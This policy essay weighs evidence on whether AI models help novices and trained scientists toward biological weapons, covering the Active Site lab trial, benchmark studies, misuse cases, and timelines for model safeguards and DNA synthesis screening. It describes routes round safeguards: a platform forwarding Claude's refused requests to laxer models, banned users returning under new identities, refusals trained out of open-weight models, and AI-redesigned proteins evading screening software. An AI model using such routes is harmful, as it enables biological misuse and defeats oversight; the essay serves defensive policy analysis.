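Researchers have run one large trial of the kind sceptics ask for. In summer 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves skills used in making a virus. About half of them could use AI models. The results came out in February 2026, and people on both sides of the dispute say they support their view.

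### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. Seventy-six participants could use only ordinary internet sources, such as search engines and YouTube. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

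Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups took safety training and a short course on using AI, but received no other teaching. They were given goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. For safety, the study used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

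The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

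| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where, among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without (a statistically significant difference). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

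Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it, although a benefit is most likely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. If AI multiplied the internet group's 6.6 per cent completion rate by that upper limit, about 15.5 per cent of novices would finish.

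The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The results also count against the experts' judgement, because the experts overestimated success in both groups, especially the group with AI.

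A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be far more determined than a student paid by the hour.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some readers saw the result as proof that the need for tacit knowledge keeps novices out. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models.

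The reanalysis focused on DNA assembly because part of that task is pure analysis, which a language model should be able to do. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. The other 44 therefore appeared to have known what to do but failed at the hands-on lab work.

The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Judging by each person's last attempt, only 29 used an approach that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21 per cent. Wrong advice from the models probably explains part of the difference. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable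 bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the task, from 12 to about 25. This assumes that all 60 would have begun with a workable approach and that 41 per cent of them would have succeeded. The AI group's completion rate would then have been 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the internet group. The estimate is likely to be too high, because the people who found the right approach despite poor advice were probably also more careful workers.

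Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. The second improvement may matter more, since novices often don't know what to ask. The team expects that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but the prediction is based on comparing the models' advice, and better advice does not always produce better laboratory work. Mak also co-wrote SecureBio's October essay arguing that inexperience is a weak barrier, so the team already had a view when it came to the data.

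The evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed even without the newer models. More than half of the internet group grew cells, although specialists had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how a skilled person moves and what healthy cells look like. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and most participants never produced the virus. Practical skill was a barrier in 2025, though smaller than the first count suggested.

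### Much larger effects on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect than the Active Site results from the same month. Researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

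Both teams used models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Their estimates, about 4.2 on a screen and 1.4 in a laboratory, are not strictly comparable because the participants and tasks differed. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the help AI gives with on-screen tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

The fourfold figure also starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post, puts novices' accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, which would mean they still got most of the problems wrong with AI. (The ratio of those rounded rates is nearer 3.4.)

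Ten of the study's participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, so expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Uplift could rise as people learn to use AI well, even if the models stop improving.

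One of the tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. When about three dozen leading virologists each answered part of it, they averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent in the Scale AI study, and recent models working alone score between 55 and 61 per cent. The experts' low average has a lot to do with the format. Test-takers must select every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so someone can know most of the answer and still get it wrong.

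AI developers have relied on results like these when deciding to strengthen safeguards. The scores are good evidence that models can supply knowledge of laboratory work that few virologists have outside their own speciality. They are weaker evidence that models would help a novice, because in the test an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in technical language. A novice in a laboratory has to do both and also recognise a bad answer.

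Nobody knows what score a model would need on SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index before a novice using it could succeed in a laboratory. The Active Site trial gives one point of comparison, for models from mid-2025. Researchers would need at least one more trial, with better models, to learn how fast laboratory success rises with test scores.

### What is known about trained users

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size for trained scientists, although they may be the first people AI helps in a dangerous way. The evidence about them consists of developers' judgements, cases of suspected misuse, and experiments with specialised tools.

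When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found that the model did not reach CB-2, its category for help with novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and, in the same document, warned about help for well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic was assessing its own product, but a company that wants to sell a model has little to gain from casting doubt on its own reassurances, so the growing doubt deserves some weight.

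The five cases of suspected misuse are a different kind of evidence because they involve real scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Singh (2026) describes two of the biological cases in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

In one case, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that forwarded refused requests to other developers' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator later regained access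 under new identities.

In the other case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. The research was at an early planning stage and could also have helped scientists recognise dangerous natural strains. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher continued with weaker ones.

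According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, none of the biological cases involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, so they show what some scientists attempted with older or weaker AI. They don't show how much the AI helped, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without it. CBS News reports Anthropic as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but that it cannot show anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon.

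Five selected cases can't show how common such work is either. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversary states and counted roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. In another quoted passage, which is more relevant to timing, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain" about its current models.

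Specialised design tools may matter more to trained users than chatbots do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Only 16 of the 285 designs worked. That 94 per cent failure rate is not much of an obstacle for a laboratory that can build and test a few hundred designs, but it still is for someone without such a laboratory.

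AI agents might also make design tools usable by people without specialist training. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models at RAND. Many of the models scored close to 80 per cent on questions about which tool suits a given job, but they did worse when the same kind of question was part of a realistic project. When the agents had to operate two of the tools themselves, most succeeded some of the time but few did so reliably. Giving them more biological background did not consistently help, so even a knowledgeable user might not know how to get good results. Lee and colleagues tested only the early steps and call for more direct tests of design.

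### Why the warning may come late

The Active Site trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared 237 days later, on 18 February 2026. The laboratory work took only the first eight weeks, and another 180 days passed between the last session and publication. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis, which changed how people should interpret the results of one of the main tasks, came out 498 days after the trial began.

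Preparation also took time. METR (2026), whose staff helped to run the trial, says it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. METR thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, rather than a shortage of money. It expects later trials to go faster.

AI developers released new models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much use of either. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models can do.

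This delay is longer than the likely adaptation buffer. Suppose Active Site had begun a trial on the day a dangerous closed model came out and reported 237 days later. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on average, so an open-weight model of similar general ability would by then have been available for almost four months. If a government waited for the trial's results before starting a countermeasure with a hypothetical lead time of one year, the open-weight model would be available for about 16 months before the countermeasure was ready. If the government started on the day the closed model was released, that gap would be eight months. These figures only illustrate the scale of the problem.

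Tests on a computer are much quicker, but they become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer distinguish well between models. A set of harder tasks still does, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. Evaluators can therefore still measure progress if they keep writing harder questions, but this gets more difficult as models overtake the experts who would have to check the answers.

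The highest thresholds already depend on slow tests with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* identifies no automated test for CB-2 newer than a task Anthropic introduced in May 2026. By September, Anthropic was judging a more capable model.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by testing it with its safeguards in place or without other tools. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the closed models often refused questions that seemed dangerous. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could do if someone removed the safeguard. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, adds that an AI agent and a design tool may together have abilities that tests of each alone would miss.

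No test measures an attack. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what a test measured and what claim the measurement can support. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model answers difficult questions, and the Active Site trial measures whether beginners can learn some basic skills in eight weeks. Neither covers obtaining dangerous materials, avoiding detection or releasing an agent, and neither can show whether AI persuades more people to attempt an attack. A model could do well on every test and still change the risk very little if the other stages remain hard. The risk could also rise because one of those stages became easier, while test scores stayed the same.

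### What each position can take from this

The best single piece of evidence about novices supports the sceptics. The most direct trial so far found no significant uplift, although specialists had predicted a large one. Predictions made in early 2025 from test scores alone, that AI would soon make novices competent in a laboratory, were wrong about that summer. But the trial didn't rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances of success, and sceptics can't extend its result to trained scientists or to the models of 2026. The reanalysis also suggests that better advice would remove part of the barrier.

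People who want countermeasures in place first can cite this delay as support. A year or more of preparation followed by 237 days of work and waiting is long compared with the life of an AI model, so policymakers who waited for proof would often be acting on evidence about models that people no longer use. This does not show that a dangerous capability is already widely available. The evidence supports starting work on defences that take a long time to build more strongly than it supports holding back AI, because holding back AI requires some confidence that the danger is near.

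The results are mildly encouraging for those who would build defences while AI development continues. Developers sold the mid-2025 models to millions of people, and the best evidence is that they helped novices only modestly with laboratory work. That may have left time for preparation, but the studies don't measure how much time remains. None of them compares how much AI helps defenders with how much it helps attackers. A trial with trained biologists could measure part of this, since developing a vaccine and making a virus require many of the same skills.

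The trial helps assess one past decision made under threshold rules, because the models it tested included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stronger safeguards as a precaution. The results, published nine months after that release, suggest that the average novice probably gained little from the model, so the safeguards may have been early. But if Anthropic had waited for the trial before adding them, it would have sold the model without them for nine months and still not had a conclusive answer. Supporters of thresholds can reasonably conclude that developers have to act on quick, imperfect tests, though no one has confirmed that a model has crossed a threshold.

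### A trial that would settle more

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Active Site trial with the best current models, again without safeguards and with harmless materials. One group would have only the internet, another would have current AI, and a third would have the models of mid-2025 if developers still make them available. The third group would show whether any change came from better AI or from participants getting better at using it.

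Such a trial needs either more people or an easier target. By a standard approximation, it would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from a base rate of 6.6 per cent, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If 30 per cent of the comparison group could complete the work, about 30 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. Researchers could raise the base rate by allowing more time, measuring progress through intermediate steps, or recruiting people with some training.

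Recruiting trained people would also fill the largest gap in the evidence. Active Site suggests extending its method to doctoral students, to practical chemistry and to biological design tools. A trial with both novices and doctoral students could separate several claims that the present evidence runs together:

- If neither group gained much from current models, sceptics would have a strong case that test scores are a poor guide to danger, and the case for expensive measures aimed at AI would weaken.
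- If novices' success rate doubled or more, people who call the risk unproven would have the demonstration they asked for, and safeguards against novice misuse would look clearly justified.
- If only the doctoral students gained, rules that focus on novices would be protecting against the wrong users, and checks on who can use advanced biological capabilities would become more important.

None of these outcomes would settle whether to slow AI or build defences alongside it, because the two camps could agree on the capability and still disagree about whether rivals would stop or whether governments would use the extra time.

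The trial would be much more useful if it were faster. Three-quarters of the 237 days fell after the laboratory work ended, so faster analysis and early publication of the main result could save several months without shortening the experiment. A permanent team with a ready laboratory could also avoid much of the preparation, and could begin before a model's release if developers gave it early access. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to support such a team. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times, and one of its two aims is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Because two AI developers have promised so much of the money, the lab would need to be free to publish results they did not like.

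## How long it takes to restrict access to models and synthetic DNA

A late warning does less harm if AI developers and DNA suppliers can respond to it within weeks. They can impose some restrictions that quickly, because a company that changes a filter on its own servers changes it for every user at once. Other restrictions need new laws, new standards or the cooperation of many companies. In 2006, advisers told the US government to make researchers buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The rule that now requires this will not be in full force until October 2027.

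### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Developers do refusal training while making a model. They give it examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of its parameters. This adds little time to a release and stops many people who simply ask. A determined user may still get round it by disguising the request, and some developers put much less work into it than others. CSIS reports that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, was easier to trick into harmful answers than its Western counterparts. Amodei said at the time that R1 had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out information useful for biological weapons.

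A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI model that checks each question and each draft answer and blocks those that look dangerous. The developer can therefore retrain it without changing the main model. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company restored access to the model with a new filter 19 days later.

The first version of such a system takes longer. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its new filters about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was already hiring people for the work in 2024, so the whole job probably took most of a year.

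Making a filter stricter stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate biology, and no level of strictness reveals why someone is asking. A filter also protects only the model it is attached to, so it could not stop the intermediary that took requests Claude had refused and sent them to more permissive models.

Verified access gives legitimate scientists the help that filters would otherwise block. The developer checks a user's identity, employer and purpose, and relaxes the restrictions for that user. OpenAI announced its biodefence programme a month after introducing GPT-Rosalind, so one company can set up a small scheme quickly. Vetting thousands of laboratories in many countries would take much longer, and the single national standard that SecureBio wants does not exist yet. Identity checks are weakest against the users who may gain most from AI, because a trained scientist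 with a real job and bad intentions would pass most of them.

### Keeping hazardous data out of design tools

According to CSIS, only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards, and the Evo models are among them. Evo's developers left data on harmful viruses out of the training set so that the model would be poor at designing such viruses. Leaving data out of one model need not take long, since developers have to choose the training data anyway. But it has to be done before training, and it doesn't help with models already in circulation.

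Researchers have also looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compared proposed measures by how practical and effective they were likely to be. It gave priority to unlearning and other ways of removing information, and to filters on the inputs and outputs of design tools. The ranking rests on projections, so it can guide what developers should try first, but it isn't evidence that any of these measures works.

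Guerra proposes tiered access to the data themselves, which would protect against every tool that someone might train on them. This would probably take years, because scientists would have to agree on which data are hazardous and archives would have to start checking users. Nobody can recall data that people have already copied, so tiered access would help most with data that laboratories have not yet produced. It could still help a lot if Wain-Hobson is right that little of the relevant data on human disease exists yet.

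Open-weight release undermines nearly all of these measures. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the filters, skip the identity checks, train away the refusals and restore knowledge that the developer left out. According to CSIS, users have already got round the main safeguard of the first Evo model by training it further on the kind of data it was missing. Such training usually needs far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Withholding data still helps if the data are hard to get, but not much if they are in a public archive.

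Safeguards on closed models can be ready in months, but they may become irrelevant as quickly if a comparable open-weight model appears. DNA screening should stay useful longer because it controls a physical product, which even someone who has removed every safeguard from a model still has to get.

### Twenty-one years to a funding rule

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that DNA suppliers like his screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, consider synthesis the most important place to stop misuse because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. Screening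 does not stop someone who obtains a pathogen another way, such as from nature or a laboratory's freezer.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how slowly the government came to require screening. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could make live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA. In June 2006, a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome, chosen to be harmless, and had it delivered to a house in London. That December, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers use only compliant suppliers.

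| Step | Date | Time since the 2006 advice |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance for suppliers | October 2010 | Almost 4 years |
| Revised voluntary guidance | 2023 | About 17 years |
| First funding rule takes effect | April 2025 | Over 18 years |
| Replacement rule, NSTM-6, issued | November 2026 | Almost 20 years |
| NSTM-6 in full force | October 2027 | Almost 21 years |

Even the voluntary guidance took more than three years to write. A government working group began in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance because officials could revise it easily and would not need a new regulator. The public had 60 days to comment on the draft. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) records only 22 responses, but some of the questions were hard. Commenters wanted suppliers to screen for dangerous sequences beyond those already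 regulated by law, but nobody had a reliable way to identify them. The National Academies concluded in 2010 that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

Five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009 and agreed on a shared screening protocol, almost a year before the government issued its final guidance. A 2015 report found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. The companies willing to screen did so within a few years, and much of the delay since then has involved companies that would not screen or screened carelessly. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

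Success with the large companies may have made further action seem less urgent. The White House started a review of the guidance in 2018, the year scientists published a way to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review lapsed after a few meetings. HHS restarted it in August 2020 and finished it in 2023. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the new version also covered customers who pass DNA on to others and manufacturers of benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

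Scientists demonstrated the danger of synthetic DNA in 2002, and the first binding rule took effect 23 years later, so demonstrating a danger isn't always enough to make governments act promptly. Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthetic DNA in the meantime, so the delay did no visible harm. But that offers little reassurance about the future if AI reduces the other obstacles to an attack.

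Acting early can also go wrong. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, but its definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably included the one used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repealing the law. A rule about screening orders could have avoided the mistake in the definition.

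### The first rule and its replacement

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the first funding rule in April 2024. Its text applied to suppliers of DNA and RNA, including cloud labs and contract laboratories that make their own. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy only from suppliers that followed the rule. Rutgers University told its staff that suppliers had to post a public statement of compliance, screen orders of 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) or longer, and keep records for three years. The minimum length for screening was to fall to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026.

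Nine days after the rule took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it by August 2025. He had already withdrawn the Biden order that the rule was based on. The new order still called for screening, with stronger enforcement and wider coverage. But officials missed the deadline, and for the next 15 months it was unclear what suppliers had to do. Epstein and colleagues write that the order canceled the funding rule, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the rule as still in force that October. He expected suppliers to have to start catching sequences based on their function as well as their resemblance to something on a list, without the guidance that officials had promised.

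The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It was 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must do four things:

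- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a verified screener
- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The biggest change is that someone other than the supplier will check whether the screening works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and verify the screeners. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and test suppliers by playing the part of an attacker. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve.

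The policy also controls what benchtop machines make. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but a laboratory that had bought one could make DNA without placing an order that a supplier would see. A machine sold under NSTM-6 must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties apply to funding recipients. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government will also link compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy, even if the government rarely punishes anyone.

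### Who can still buy without screening

NSTM-6 does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of worldwide purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. If federally funded organisations also account for three-quarters of US spending, the policy directly covers about 23 to 30 per cent of the world market.

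That share probably overstates how much risk the policy removes. Someone planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant, and may well be among the customers the policy doesn't cover. The policy will still reach some of those customers indirectly, because a supplier that has paid for a verified screener may find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI points out that suppliers aren't required to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

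*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a *Science* news story in which biosecurity experts pointed out other gaps in the policy. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but was concerned that it exempts fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in laboratories. She also pointed out that scientists can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic copy.

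The exemption for short fragments is a problem because the technology has changed. HHS left them out of its screening guidance in 2010 partly because it was harder to build a dangerous agent from them. Screening them also produces more false alarms, since a short sequence can match many harmless organisms by chance. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report that because of new assembly techniques, screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Reducing the minimum length for screening from 200 to 50 nucleotides helps, and they are supporting work on screening still shorter fragments.

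NIST may not have the money to do all this by October 2027. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and CSIS warned in 2025 that the administration was proposing to cut NIST's budget. Endy said NIST had a great deal to finish in a short time. A later president could also change the policy as easily as Trump changed the last one.

### A law for every supplier

Two bills in Congress would cover customers whether or not they have federal funding. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, so that officials could adapt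 the rules as the technology changes. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that suppliers would face audits and simulated attacks.

H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan bill in the House. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants their sponsors to combine them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines. Commerce would have one year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as known ones.

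Many of the companies that the law would regulate support it. In June 2026, leaders of American synthetic DNA companies and the heads of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gammack explains that a supplier would want a mandate because screening is expensive and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could also protect large companies from competition, because small companies would find it harder to bear the cost of compliance.

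Industry support has not yet produced a law. Gene synthesis bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 did not pass. NTI is aiming for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027, Commerce used its full year, and suppliers then had the same 340-day introduction period as in NSTM-6, the law would be in full force around June 2029.

State laws could come sooner, and legislators in California and New York have proposed them. Gammack prefers a national law because customers could get around rules that vary by state.

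Other governments are no further ahead. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but the guidance is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding rule. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

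China and India have no national screening policy, although the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American law covering the whole market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to US customers. That assumes suppliers would apply the same checks to all their customers, but they could screen only their American orders.

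Screening could remain incomplete even if Sentinel Bio meets its targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to companies that screen, about 72 per cent of all companies would meet both standards (0.8 × 0.9). A malicious customer who chose a supplier at random would then have about a 28 per cent chance of finding one that did not meet both.

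A customer who knew which suppliers to avoid would do better than that. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims to keep the public from learning which suppliers are weak. Its fourth target is to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Monrad and colleagues admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then put less effort into it. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

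### Fixing a weakness before anyone used it

Screening software can improve much faster than screening law. In October 2025, Science published a study led by Microsoft researchers, who tested whether AI could redesign proteins so that DNA suppliers' software no longer recognised them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some of the redesigned sequences got past the software. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

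This is a small example of acting before a danger matures. Nobody waited for proof that an attacker could use the weakness, and the fix was cheap enough that there was little reason to wait. The people who found the problem could also tell the companies about it privately. A similar weakness in a vaccine would be much harder to keep quiet for as long as it takes to make a new vaccine.

The fix doesn't end the problem, because AI design tools will keep improving. US suppliers have relied heavily on official lists. CSIS counts only 63 agents and toxins on the main list, or about 150 items when export controls also apply. NIST has spent several years working on ways to measure whether screeners can recognise what a sequence does, even if it resembles nothing on a list. Suppliers also have to install each update, and under a voluntary system, better software makes no difference at those that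 never screened.

### What can be ready in months

The times below are approximate, and several are inferences from a single case.

| Control | Time to a first working version | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of making each model | Little extra work |
| Filters on a closed model | Most of a year, then weeks for an update | Testing, and reducing false alarms |
| Verified access at one company | Weeks to months | Vetting users |
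| Leaving data out of one design tool | Months, before training | Deciding what is hazardous |
| Tiered access to biological data | Probably years | Agreement between scientists, archives and governments |
| An update to DNA screening software | Probably months | Getting suppliers to install it |
| Screening as a condition of US funding | 11 months from the final policy, almost 21 years from the first proposal | Political decisions, standards and testing |
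| Screening for all US customers | About two years after a law passes | Passing the law |

Most controls that can be ready in months are ones a single company can introduce on its own systems. Developers can reasonably wait for test results before tightening these controls, provided they have already built a first version. This is consistent with how Anthropic and OpenAI have used capability thresholds.

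Controls that have to cover every supplier, laboratory or country take years, and most of that time is spent on decisions rather than engineering. Governments can't do much to shorten a vaccine's clinical trials, but Congress could remove most of the remaining delay in DNA screening by passing a law that much of the industry already supports. If Congress waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices make viruses, it will add the length of that trial to a process that already needs about two years after the vote.

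## How long it takes to prepare detection, protective equipment and vaccines

Controls on AI models and DNA orders will sometimes fail. After an attack, people depend on defences that detect the pathogen, keep it out of their lungs or treat the disease. Most of these take years to prepare, and some cannot be finished until scientists know which pathogen they face.

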